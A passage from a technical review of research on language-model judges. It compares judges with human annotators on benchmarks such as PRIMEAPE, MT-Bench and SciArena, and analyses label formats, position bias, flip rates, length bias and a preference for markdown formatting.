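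These differences can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. When judges rated the fluency of summaries, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. Across the experiments, judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

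The main weakness of this work is that the human response sets are simulated. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers assumed a range of values for people, based on the range measured in the models. The results show how badly validation can go wrong, but not how often it does. If people seldom find a second label reasonable, the problem is small, because the best of the forced-choice measures did almost as well as response sets until the chance that a person would also accept the rejected label reached 20% to 30%.

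The simplest remedy is to offer a clearly defined "tie" or "maybe" option. Guerdan and colleagues found that where this is impossible, collecting both kinds of rating on 100 items recovers most of the lost information.

### Faults in the human labels

Human raters also have biases, and a judge that avoids them will disagree with the raters in cases where the judge is right. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared crowd workers' overall scores with the specific errors in each answer, and found that the workers gave too little weight to factual errors. It also varied how assertive the answers sounded, and found that crowd workers noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. The answers came from models that are now several generations old, but the weakness is in the readers, and better models make errors that are harder to spot.

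People also tend to choose longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a multilingual test set for judges, annotators picked the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons, though longer answers may also contain more of what the reader needs.

Human labels often come from small groups of similar people. The MT-Bench raters were mostly graduate students, and *PRIMEAPE* relied on 15 annotators and a lead for seven languages. Of the 11 annotators who answered a survey, 10 were under 40, 10 had a university degree and seven were Black or African. Such a group can probably judge whether an answer follows an instruction as well as any other group could, but it can't represent the public's view of whether a joke is offensive.

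### PRIMEAPE: seven languages and five criteria

*PRIMEAPE* contains 2,205 pairs of answers to 243 instructions in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. English has 1,242 pairs, and each of the other languages has between 86 and 200. Five models answered each instruction, which gives ten possible pairs per instruction. Annotators compared the answers in each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They chose one answer or a tie on each criterion, for a total of 11,025 labels, and briefly explained each choice. Each pair took them about 12 minutes.

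One annotator labelled each pair and a second person reviewed the work, so the dataset has no rate of agreement between people. Without that rate, the highest score a judge could reach is unknown. A low score may mean that the judge is poor or that another annotator would also have disagreed with the label.

Mikhailov and colleagues scored twelve judges with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. A label's F1 combines the share of the judge's uses of that label that were right with the share of the human uses that the judge matched. A rare label therefore counts as much as a common one. The baseline in the table always gives the most common human label. All scores are averages over the languages.

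| Criterion | Human ties | Baseline | Best judge | Weakest judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 42.7% | 23.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 58.5 | Phi-4-mini, 24.2 |
| Naturalness | 38.4% | 26.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 40.2 | Phi-4-mini, 21.1 |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% | 29.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.2 | Phi-4-mini, 19.3 |
| Safety | 94.6% | 39.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46.1 | Llama 3.1 8B, 8.1 |
| Overall quality | 13.8% | 22.9 | Qwen3-32B, 51.0 | Phi-4-mini, 26.9 |

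Averaged over the criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.4, GPT-5 46.8, Qwen3-32B 46.5, DeepSeek-V3 45.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 44.3. Phi-4-mini came last with 21.5. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may do better. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro (68.8%) beat the baseline (66.0%) in plain accuracy, because the other judges called far fewer ties than people did. The same tendency seems to lower kappa on MT-Bench, and *PRIMEAPE* shows it directly.

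Scores varied widely by language. The median judge scored 56.2 in Hindi and between 35.4 and 44.5 in the other six languages. The annotators' use of ties may explain much of this gap, so the higher Hindi score doesn't necessarily mean that judges understand Hindi best. Hindi annotators called ties on only 2.5% of pairs for naturalness and 2.0% for overall quality, which favors judges that rarely call ties. French annotators called ties on 95.1% of pairs for naturalness, where the best judge scored 32.9 and the baseline scored 48.8.

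The few annotators in each language probably had different ideas of what a tie was, since it is hard to believe that French answers are almost always equally natural and Hindi answers almost never are. Guerdan and colleagues describe this problem. Mikhailov and colleagues caution against attributing the differences to language alone, since the English part also has more instructions and answers from older models.

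As in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the judges made many of the same errors. The five best judges agreed with each other more than with people, with a kappa of 0.46 compared with 0.28. On 8.9% of the comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human label was different. In 57% of those cases, the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie. A majority vote of the five scored 48.9, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

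A judge's explanation doesn't help a reader spot these errors. Mikhailov and colleagues gave 390 of the judges' explanations to people who could see neither the instruction nor the answers, and asked which answer each explanation favoured. When the judge's verdict contradicted the human label, the readers identified the judge's choice from 87% of the explanations and the human choice from only 2%. The explanations were coherent even when the verdicts contradicted the human labels, so a developer who reads them can check whether a judge is consistent but not whether it is right.

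Asking judges for explanations didn't reliably improve their verdicts. It raised the average score by 1.4 points when judges assessed all five criteria together and lowered it by 1.5 points when they assessed each separately. The gain came mainly from three weak judges that often failed to give a readable verdict without an explanation. Six of the other nine judges did worse with explanations.

### Safety and moral questions

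The safety labels in *PRIMEAPE* mostly test whether a judge can recognise that neither answer is more harmful, because the instructions were ordinary requests, such as how to sew on a button, and annotators skipped any pair that contained a refusal. GPT-4o-mini and two large Llama models matched only 6% of the Yoruba safety labels because they nearly always judged one answer safer. If a developer trained a model on these judges' safety labels, the model would learn whatever other quality had led the judges to prefer one answer.

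Harder cases need many raters from different groups, which the DICES dataset provides for 350 conversations between people and a chatbot, many of them provocative. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared GPT-4's safety ratings of these conversations with those of 112 people from ten groups defined by race and gender. GPT-4's ratings correlated more strongly with the average human rating (0.59) than the median person's did (0.51).

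However, GPT-4 couldn't predict which conversations one group would find more unsafe than another. The researchers also tested whether it matched some groups' ratings better than others', but concluded that the dataset was too small to tell. People within the same group varied a great deal in how closely they agreed with GPT-4, so race and gender explain only part of the disagreement.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 real moral dilemmas and the spread of human verdicts on each, then asked language models to judge them. The models reproduced the human verdicts when most people agreed, but their agreement with people fell sharply as people disagreed more with each other. The models also drew on a narrower range of values than people did when explaining their verdicts.

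This evidence suggests that a language model judge rates like the average person when people largely agree. On contested items, no one has shown that its ratings match those of one demographic group, and they don't reflect how opinion is divided. Failing to reflect that division is a serious fault when annotators serve, in Coyne's terms, as evidence of what a community finds acceptable.

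## Does the order of the answers change the verdict?

The order in which a judge reads two answers does not affect which is better, so any effect of order on the verdict is an error. Researchers measure this error by showing the judge each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time.

### Position bias and flip rate

Suppose a judge compares answers X and Y twice, once with X shown first and then with Y shown first. The order made no difference if the judge chooses X both times, but if it chooses whichever answer is shown first, its verdict flips from X to Y. The flip rate is the share of answer pairs for which the verdict changes when the order is swapped.

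Position bias measures whether the flips favour one place. Norman and colleagues define it as

position bias = | share of verdicts won by the first answer − 0.5 |

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders. It picks the same answer both times in 80 pairs, the answer shown first both times in 15, and the answer shown second both times in 5. Its flip rate is 20%. The answer shown first wins one verdict in each of the 80 stable pairs and two in each of the 15, which makes 110 of 200, so the position bias is 0.05. If the flips had split 10 and 10, the flip rate would still be 20%, but the position bias would be 0 because the judge would favour neither position overall.

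Other studies subtract the second answer's share of the verdicts from the first answer's. This score runs from −1 to +1, and its sign shows which position the judge favours. If there are no ties, it is twice the measure above, so the judge in the example would score +0.10.

### From the early studies to 2026

Wang, Li and colleagues drew early attention to the problem in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, a 2024 conference paper. Norman and colleagues cite that paper and a later one by Shi and colleagues for flip rates of 25% to 50% across a range of judges. In their own tests on MT-Bench in spring 2026, they found much lower rates, from 3.5% to 18.9%, with an average of 9.9% over 17 judges. They also measured position bias for all 21 judges. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, and was below 0.05 for twelve judges.

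The table shows eight of the judges. The last column gives test-retest reliability, which measures how well a judge's verdicts match when it judges the same pairs again in the same order. A score of 1 means they match perfectly.

| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Test-retest, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
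| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.954 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

Flip rates were higher on *JudgeBench*, whose questions are harder, for 13 of the 17 judges. They were lower for the other four, though the paper's text mentions only the two with the largest proportional drops, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These two also picked the correct answer on about 96% of *JudgeBench* items, compared with 65% to 68% for Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 3 8B. These differences probably arise because order decides the verdict when a judge can't identify the better answer.

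Answer order can account for much of a weak judge's error. GPT-4o-mini changes its verdict on 38% of *JudgeBench* items when the two answers are swapped. One of the answers is objectively correct, so (ties aside) each change means the judge is wrong in one of the two orders. If it saw each pair once, in random order, it would lose about 19 percentage points of accuracy this way, out of a total error of 32 points. On hard items, the weakest judges of 2026 still change their verdicts at rates within the range found in the early studies.

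The two answers in a training pair are often close in quality, so a developer who tests a judge only on pairs from models of unequal ability will probably underestimate how often answer order changes its verdict during training.

### Why the studies disagree

Soumik (2026) calls position bias negligible in *Judging the Judges* (not the paper of the same name by Thakur and colleagues). None of the five judges in that study scored above 0.04 on the scale from −1 to +1. Mikhailov and colleagues found an average of +0.14 for the twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE*, the multilingual test set. Their judges chose the answer shown first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, chose the answer shown second in both orders in 4.2%, and kept the same verdict in only 64.8%. In the remaining 16%, the verdict changed between a winner and a tie.

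The tasks explain part of the difference. Soumik gave the judges 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed them to call a tie. A judge that recognizes the answers as identical has no reason to choose either, so the test can miss a bias that appears when two answers differ but are about equally good. The sample is also small enough that a score of 0.04 is a difference of just two verdicts.

All three studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to zero each time. Llama 3.3 70B scored at most 0.04 on identical answers and +0.19 on *PRIMEAPE*. Its 0.057 on MT-Bench would be about 0.11 on the same scale if it called no ties. The choice of test therefore matters much more for some judges than for others.

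The measured bias also depends on the choice of judges. The average of +0.14 on *PRIMEAPE* combines two very different groups. Seven judges scored between +0.13 and +0.48, and the small models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored highest. The other five, which agreed best with people, scored between −0.07 and +0.01. GPT-5 scored lowest, slightly favouring the second answer.

Model size doesn't reliably predict how biased a judge is, however. Llama 3.1 70B scored +0.24 on *PRIMEAPE*, and Norman and colleagues found more bias in GPT-5.4 (0.083) than in the smaller GPT-5.4-mini (0.013). They had predicted that three models built to reason before answering would all stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. All three ran with their reasoning switched off or limited, so this result is weak evidence about whether reasoning reduces the bias.

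The preference for the first answer also varies with the criterion and the language. Mikhailov and colleagues found that it was strongest for relevance (+0.20) and weakest for naturalness (+0.06). It was about +0.20 in English, Norwegian and Spanish, and below +0.10 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. Verdicts could be unstable even when the score was near zero. Qwen3-32B scored −0.01 but kept its verdict in only 68.1% of comparisons when the order was swapped.

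### How a judge can be both consistent and biased

Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of the 17 judges, 0.992, and the highest position bias of the 21. Norman and colleagues call this combination the consistency-bias paradox. The two results are compatible because test-retest reliability is measured with the answers in the same order each time. A judge that always chose the first answer would repeat every verdict and have the largest possible position bias.

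The judges were highly reliable partly because Norman and colleagues ran them all at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable next word each time. They cite earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. Asking a judge like Qwen 3 8B the same question five times and taking the majority would not remove its bias, because it would give nearly the same answer each time.

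A flip rate is hard to interpret without a test-retest result, because verdicts can also change between runs in the same order. MiniMax M2.7 has a flip rate of 18.1%, almost the same as Qwen's, but its position bias is only 0.020. Over three runs, its individual verdicts matched its own majority verdict 94.3% of the time, which implies that two runs in the same order differ on about 11% of pairs. Many of its flips would probably have occurred without a swap. For Qwen, the corresponding figure is about 1%, so nearly all of its flips are due to order.

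The exact size of Qwen's position bias is uncertain because Norman and colleagues report 0.192, about twice the maximum their definition allows if there are no ties. Under that definition, the bias can't exceed half the flip rate, so Qwen's limit would be about 0.095. If all 20 flips in the earlier example had favoured the first answer, it would have won 120 of 200 verdicts, a bias of 0.10. Eight other judges also exceed their limits.

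The reported values may be the first answer's share minus the second answer's, a difference that can be as large as the flip rate. The values for all 17 judges fit that reading to within 0.006. If it is right, Qwen chose its favoured position about 60% of the time, not 69%. Ties could also explain the excess, but Qwen would have had to declare ties in roughly a fifth or more of its verdicts, and judges on MT-Bench seem to declare far fewer. Qwen is the most biased judge in the table on either reading.

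### Judging both orders

The usual remedy, which Zheng and colleagues applied to GPT-4, is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes. The final label then no longer depends on which answer came first, apart from random variation between runs. Swapping doesn't correct a preference for a feature of the answer itself, such as markdown, because a judge with that preference will choose the markdown answer in both orders. Soumik found that swapping changed judges' preference for markdown by no more than 0.06.

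Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments. Soumik's results show that its effect on agreement with people depends largely on how the benchmark treats ties. LLMBar is a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
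| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

On MT-Bench, where people sometimes declare ties, swapping the order of the answers raised every judge's score slightly. Only the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash was statistically significant, and it lost significance after correction for the study's 20 comparisons. On LLMBar, swapping lowered every judge's score by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

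The losses on LLMBar come from how ties are scored, not from the judges getting worse at telling good answers from bad. A tie always counts as wrong there, but when a judge's verdict flips with the order, a single verdict is right in one of the two orders. If a developer is ranking models and counts a tie as half a win for each, judging each pair in both orders gives the same average result as judging it once in random order, with less random error.

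Showing the answers in random order stops the bias from favouring particular answers, and it takes one call per pair instead of the two needed to judge both orders. Suppose a judge keeps its choice on 80 out of 100 pairs when the order is swapped. Judging all 100 pairs in both orders takes 200 calls and gives 80 stable verdicts and 20 ties. The same 200 calls could judge 200 pairs once each, which would give about 160 stable verdicts and 40 that depend on order. When new pairs are easy to produce, as they are in AI feedback, the larger set may be more useful, although it contains more wrong labels and the developer can't tell which ones they are.

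### What the ties lose

A tie after a reversal can mean either that the answers are equally good or that the judge can't tell which is better. It also discards any partial preference. Suppose a judge gives X a 90% chance of being better when X comes first and a 40% chance when X comes second. The rule records a tie because the judge reversed its choice, but the average is 65% in favour of X. A developer with access to the probabilities can keep that average as a soft label, like those in *Constitutional AI*.

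The number of ties that swapping creates is less clear. Claude Sonnet 4 had 32.8% ties on MT-Bench under the swap rule, which Soumik attributes mainly to reversals. But the same model reversed its verdict on only 7.4% of MT-Bench pairs in tests by Norman and colleagues, and swapping barely changed its agreement with people. The model may have declared many of the ties itself under Soumik's very short prompt. With swapping still in use, a longer prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria cut its ties to 12.5% and raised its agreement with people from 58.8% to 69.5%.

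Verdicts lost to ties matter in training because the model can't learn from a tie which answer is better. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models by having a judge compare several answers to the same question and rewarding the winners. If every comparison is a tie, all the answers earn the same reward and the model doesn't change.

But extra verdicts are not always useful. Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared four judge prompts and found that prompts that avoid ties tended to produce more contradictions, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. One prompt produced contradictions in 2.3% of sets of four answers, compared with 5.7% to 6.7% for the others. With a plain win-rate reward, the model trained on that prompt's verdicts scored 51.6 on Arena-Hard, a test judged by another language model, and the other three models scored between 50.2 and 51.2. These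 differences are about the size of the variation between training runs, so they don't show that ties help, but they suggest that a developer can do without some doubtful verdicts and not harm the trained model.

In training, a judge that favours one position mostly adds noise if the order is random, because the model being trained can't control where its answer appears. A fixed order is riskier when comparing models. If a company always puts its new model's answers first, a judge that favours the first answer, such as Llama 3.3 70B, will give that model an advantage unrelated to the quality of its answers.

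### Do people have the same bias?

Human raters may also favour the first answer, but the evidence here is weak. Excluding ties, the annotators for *PRIMEAPE* preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. If the better answer was equally likely to come first or second, this would be a larger order effect than the average judge's. But only one annotator saw each pair, and in only one order, so the figure could also mean that the better answer came first more often. The judges' score of +0.14 doesn't have this problem, because each judge saw both orders.

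To measure how answer order affects human verdicts, a different group of raters would have to judge the same pairs in each order, so that nobody judges a pair twice and remembers the first verdict.

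## Do judges like long and formatted answers more than people do?

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't reveal a preference for length, because the longer answer is still longer when it comes second. Counting how often a judge picks the longer answer also isn't enough to show that it likes length more than people do. If it picks the longer answer in 65 of 100 pairs, that answer may have been better in all 65, or human raters may have picked the longer answer just as often.

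### Three measures of length bias

A full test would therefore check whether the judge prefers longer answers, whether those answers are better, and whether people prefer them as strongly as the judge does. Each common measure leaves out at least one of these checks.

The simplest measure is the correlation between the verdict on each pair and the difference in length (answer A minus answer B). If the gap in length is always the same size and the longer answer wins 60% of the time, the correlation is 0.2. A positive correlation shows that longer answers tend to win, but it doesn't show why they win.

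Matched pairs, like the padded lists in the MT-Bench paper, test for length bias by comparing a longer and a shorter answer with the same content. A judge's bias score is the share of verdicts that favor the longer answer minus the share that favor the shorter one, so a neutral judge scores 0. That score alone doesn't show whether people are neutral too.

Researchers can compare judges with people directly by measuring how often each picks the longer answer in the same pairs, then subtracting the human rate from the judge's. But a higher rate for the judge may not reflect a preference for length itself, because the longer answers may also have better content, which the judge may detect more often than people do.

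In 2026, Norman and colleagues published correlations for MT-Bench, Soumik published results on padded pairs, and Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with the annotators of *PRIMEAPE*. The table shows the five judges Soumik tested.

| Judge | Correlation of verdict with length, MT-Bench | Longer minus shorter, padded pairs | Judge minus people, *PRIMEAPE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +9.9 points |
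| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +2.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +6.6 points |

The results in the columns mostly conflict. Claude Sonnet 4 has the highest correlation of the five judges but the lowest score on padded pairs. Based on the correlations, none of the judges appears to have a length bias.

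### Why the correlations are probably wrong

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, and all had correlations below 0.011. The researchers recommend that evaluators stop treating length bias as a main concern under standard pairwise prompts, but caution that they used one prompt and one measure of length.

But these correlations are suspiciously small. With 2,391 comparisons, two unrelated quantities would typically show a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02 by chance, positive or negative. Here, 18 of the 21 values are within 0.005 of zero.

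The likely cause is how the analysis combined the two orders. Suppose answer X is 100 words longer than answer Y, and a judge prefers X because of its length. The judge picks A when X is in position A, and B when the answers are swapped. The length difference (A minus B) is +100 in the first order and should change to −100 in the second, so that both verdicts count as evidence of a length preference. If the analysis keeps +100 for both, the second verdict cancels the first, and even a judge that always picks the longer answer gets a correlation of 0.

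Norman and colleagues don't state which they did, so this is only an inference, but it fits the numbers. If stable verdicts cancel out, only the pairs whose verdict flips with the order can contribute to the correlation. At the flip rates these judges showed on MT-Bench, chance would then produce correlations of roughly 0.003 to 0.007, about the size of most of the published values.

An unbiased judge should also show a clearly positive correlation wherever longer answers tend to be better or people tend to prefer them. The *PRIMEAPE* annotators favoured the longer answer about 60% of the time, so a judge that copied them perfectly would have a correlation of around 0.2. A true value near zero on such data would mean that judges favour length far less than people do. The paper gives no human figure for MT-Bench, and it would be unwise to conclude from these correlations that length bias has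 gone away.

### Padded answers

Soumik's test used 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each question, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version averaging 178. The expansion was supposed to add detail but no new facts, so Soumik counted a tie as the correct verdict.

Three judges preferred the longer version. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, which means it chose the longer answer 72% of the time if it called no ties. With only 50 pairs, a neutral judge could easily score 0.14 above or below zero by chance, so the results for Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) and GPT-4o (−0.04) are compatible with no preference, although Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise answers. The scores of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are about three times that margin, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

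One of the paper's four main claims is that all five judges prefer conciseness, but its results table contradicts this. The claim seems to be left over from an earlier analysis that used the position of the answers instead of their actual length. In 16 of the 50 pairs, Gemini's intended expansion was shorter than the original. The table above gives the corrected scores, which use actual length.

This correction leaves two smaller problems. In those 16 pairs the longer answer is the original, so a judge that chooses it isn't rewarding padding. Also, the longer answer came first in 34 pairs and second in 16, and the judges saw each pair in only one order. If Llama favoured the first answer here as strongly as it did on *PRIMEAPE*, that would account for about 0.07 of its 0.44.

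The scores also depend on the prompt, so a judge that looks neutral about length under one prompt may not be neutral under another. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step, Claude's score rose from −0.12 to +0.06 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.26.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that no human raters judged the padded pairs. A 178-word explanation can be easier to follow than a 64-word one with the same facts, and many readers might choose it. The scores show that some judges aren't neutral about padding, but not whether they like it more than people do.

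### When the longer answer contains more

One objection to research on length bias is that longer answers are often better. A judge that ignored length would still usually pick them if they covered more of the question. Soumik tested this with 25 pairs, made by cutting thorough answers, averaging 485 words, at a sentence boundary to about 40% of their length, so the longer version was always more complete.

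Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the complete answer every time, while GPT-4o did so in 96% of pairs and Llama 3.3 70B in 88%. Soumik acknowledges that these results prove little on their own, because a judge that only counted words would score 100%.

They become informative next to the padded pairs. The longer answer was about 2.7 times as long as the shorter one in the truncated pairs and 2.8 times as long in the padded ones. Counting a tie as half a choice, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the longer answer 70% of the time when the extra words were padding and 100% of the time when they were content. Claude went from 44% to 100%, and Llama from 72% to 88%. So the judges do respond to content, and a preference for length comes on top of that in some of them. (A judge that reacts to the number of extra words rather than the ratio might also show part of this increase, since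 the truncated pairs differed by about 300 words and the padded pairs by about 115.)

The objection therefore limits what a raw preference for long answers can prove, but it doesn't explain the padded results. Llama had the strongest preference for padding and made the most mistakes on truncated answers. Compared with other judges, a judge like that rewards a model in training more for adding words and less for adding substance.

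### Judges and annotators on the same answers

On *PRIMEAPE*, the twelve judges favoured the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons on average, compared with 60.2% for the annotators. Ten of the twelve favoured it more than the annotators did. Among those ten, Mikhailov and colleagues found the largest gap in GPT-4o-mini (11.3 percentage points) and the smallest in Llama 3.1 8B (1.8) and Qwen3-32B (2.2). The gap for GPT-5 was 3.7 points. The other two judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured the longer answer less than the annotators did, but they often failed to give a readable verdict. Llama 3.1 8B had the same problem, and excluding all three raises the average gap from 4.7 to 6.5 points.

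The excess depends on how much the answers differ in length. For overall quality, it was −0.2 points when the lengths differed by less than 25%, and +9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long. Two answers from one model to the same prompt are probably closer in length than answers from two different models, so the bias in a typical training label may be nearer the lower figure. The bias would grow if the model began to write some much longer answers.

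Ties account for part of the judges' extra preference for long answers. When an annotator called a tie but the judge picked a winner, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. This is a weaker form of the effect in the earlier worked example with ties. On safety, where annotators nearly always called a tie, all twelve judges favoured the longer answer more than people did, by an average of 6.2 points. There is no obvious reason why a longer answer to a harmless question, such as how to sew on a button, would be safer.

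The excess was largest for naturalness (6.5 points) and smallest for relevance (1.4 points). It may be small for relevance because people also reward an answer for covering more of the request.

A judge can favour longer answers often without favouring them more than people do. In Hindi, the judges favoured the longer answer 74.2% of the time, their highest rate in any language, but the annotators did so 77.0% of the time, 2.8 points more. In English, the judges favoured it only 61.4% of the time, but this was 7.5 points more than the annotators' 53.9%. A developer who wants a judge to match its annotators therefore has a larger problem in English, while one who wants a judge to ignore length has a larger problem in Hindi.

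Mikhailov and colleagues note that length and content vary together in their data. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4 showed no preference for padding in Soumik's test but still exceeded the annotators by 6.6 points. It may give more credit than the annotators do for the extra material in a long answer, which is different from rewarding filler.

### Scientific answers and their citations

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of length and content statistically. They used two datasets in which researchers had chosen between two AI answers, both with citations, to a scientific question. SciArena supplied 12,249 comparisons of answers from 23 models, and ResearchQA supplied 169 comparisons between GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four open models then judged each pair twice, once in each order.

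For each set of verdicts, Hou and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the winner from several differences between the two answers at once. These included differences in length, number of citations, citation diversity, and unique content, which is the share of an answer's meaning that the other answer doesn't cover, as estimated by a language model. Citation diversity is high when an answer spreads its citations over many sources. An answer that cites four sources once each scores 2, and one that cites the same source four times scores 0.

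The table shows how much an answer's chance of winning rises, in percentage points, when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation and the other features stay the same. Results in parentheses are not statistically significant.

| Rater | Length, SciArena | Unique content, SciArena | Citation diversity, SciArena | Citation count, SciArena | Length, ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
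| People | (−1.2) | +4.2 | +1.8 | −3.5 | +21.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.1 | +11.3 | +7.5 | −2.1 | +9.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +11.1 | +13.5 | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +11.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | +9.4 | +18.0 | +6.2 | (−0.4) | +5.9 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | (0.0) | +9.2 | +7.0 | −12.8 | (no clear effect) |

On SciArena, three of the four judges favoured length by 9 to 11 points, while people didn't favour it at all. This is some of the best evidence that judges have a length bias of their own, because the comparison roughly controls for content and includes many human verdicts on the same pairs. The fourth judge, Skywork-Critic, is the only one that its developer trained specifically to judge answers. It neither favoured nor penalised length, but it penalised high numbers of citations far more than people did.

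In ResearchQA, by contrast, people favoured length about twice as strongly as any of the judges did. This evidence is weaker because it comes from only 169 comparisons and one pair of models, so length could stand in for any other difference between GPT-4.1-mini's answers and Gemini's. Still, it shows that correcting for length based on one set of questions could make a judge's preferences less like people's on another.

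People and the language model judges also differed on faulty references. In ResearchQA, some answers cited sources that were missing from the reference list, or listed sources that the text never cited. People penalised these mismatches by 10.1 points per standard deviation, while the judges showed no comparable effect. Training a model on these judges' ratings would do little to discourage such mismatches.

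Hou and colleagues then altered one answer's reference list in each ResearchQA pair. Inserting wrong publication years or shuffling the words in titles lowered every judge's preference for the answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. But random wrong years in the past lowered it more than years in the future, which are plainly impossible. The judges respond to changes in the references, but it isn't clear that they identify what is wrong.

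Hou and colleagues stress that these correlations don't show what caused a verdict. Their estimate of unique content is also crude, so some of the apparent effect of length may still come from better explanations. When they instructed the judge on SciArena not to let length influence its evaluation, between 97% and 99% of the verdicts stayed the same. Prompts for judges have included such an instruction since the 2023 MT-Bench paper, and these results suggest it does very little.

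### Markdown and plain prose

Format can matter even more than length. Markdown uses simple marks to turn text into headings, bullet points and bold type. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 50 answers, each in two versions with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. Each score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, and each topic has ten pairs.

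| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Facts | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |
| All topics | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |

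Claude always chose markdown for mathematics and facts, but showed no preference in creative writing. Style bias was much larger than length bias for Claude and the Gemini models. Llama's length bias (+0.44) was slightly larger than its style bias (+0.40), which contradicts Soumik's claim that style bias was much larger for every judge.

The pattern across topics suggests that judges favor formatting where it helps the reader. Headings and numbered steps make a calculation easier to follow, but they would spoil a short story. If people prefer markdown for the same reason, the judges' preference reflects a real advantage rather than a bias.

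Soumik checked this with 30 of the pairs. Two people chose the answer they would rather read and use, and they picked markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Llama's figure understates its preference, because it chose prose in only 3% of pairs and called the rest ties. Counting each tie as half a choice puts Llama at 85% and GPT-4o at about 57%, the same as the two people.

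There were only two human raters, and one was Soumik himself. He randomised the order of the answers but could still see which one had headings and bullet points, so he could have recognised what each pair was testing. The two raters agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance, and picked markdown 63% and 50% of the time. Their average is therefore weak evidence of what readers in general prefer, and some readers may like markdown a great deal.

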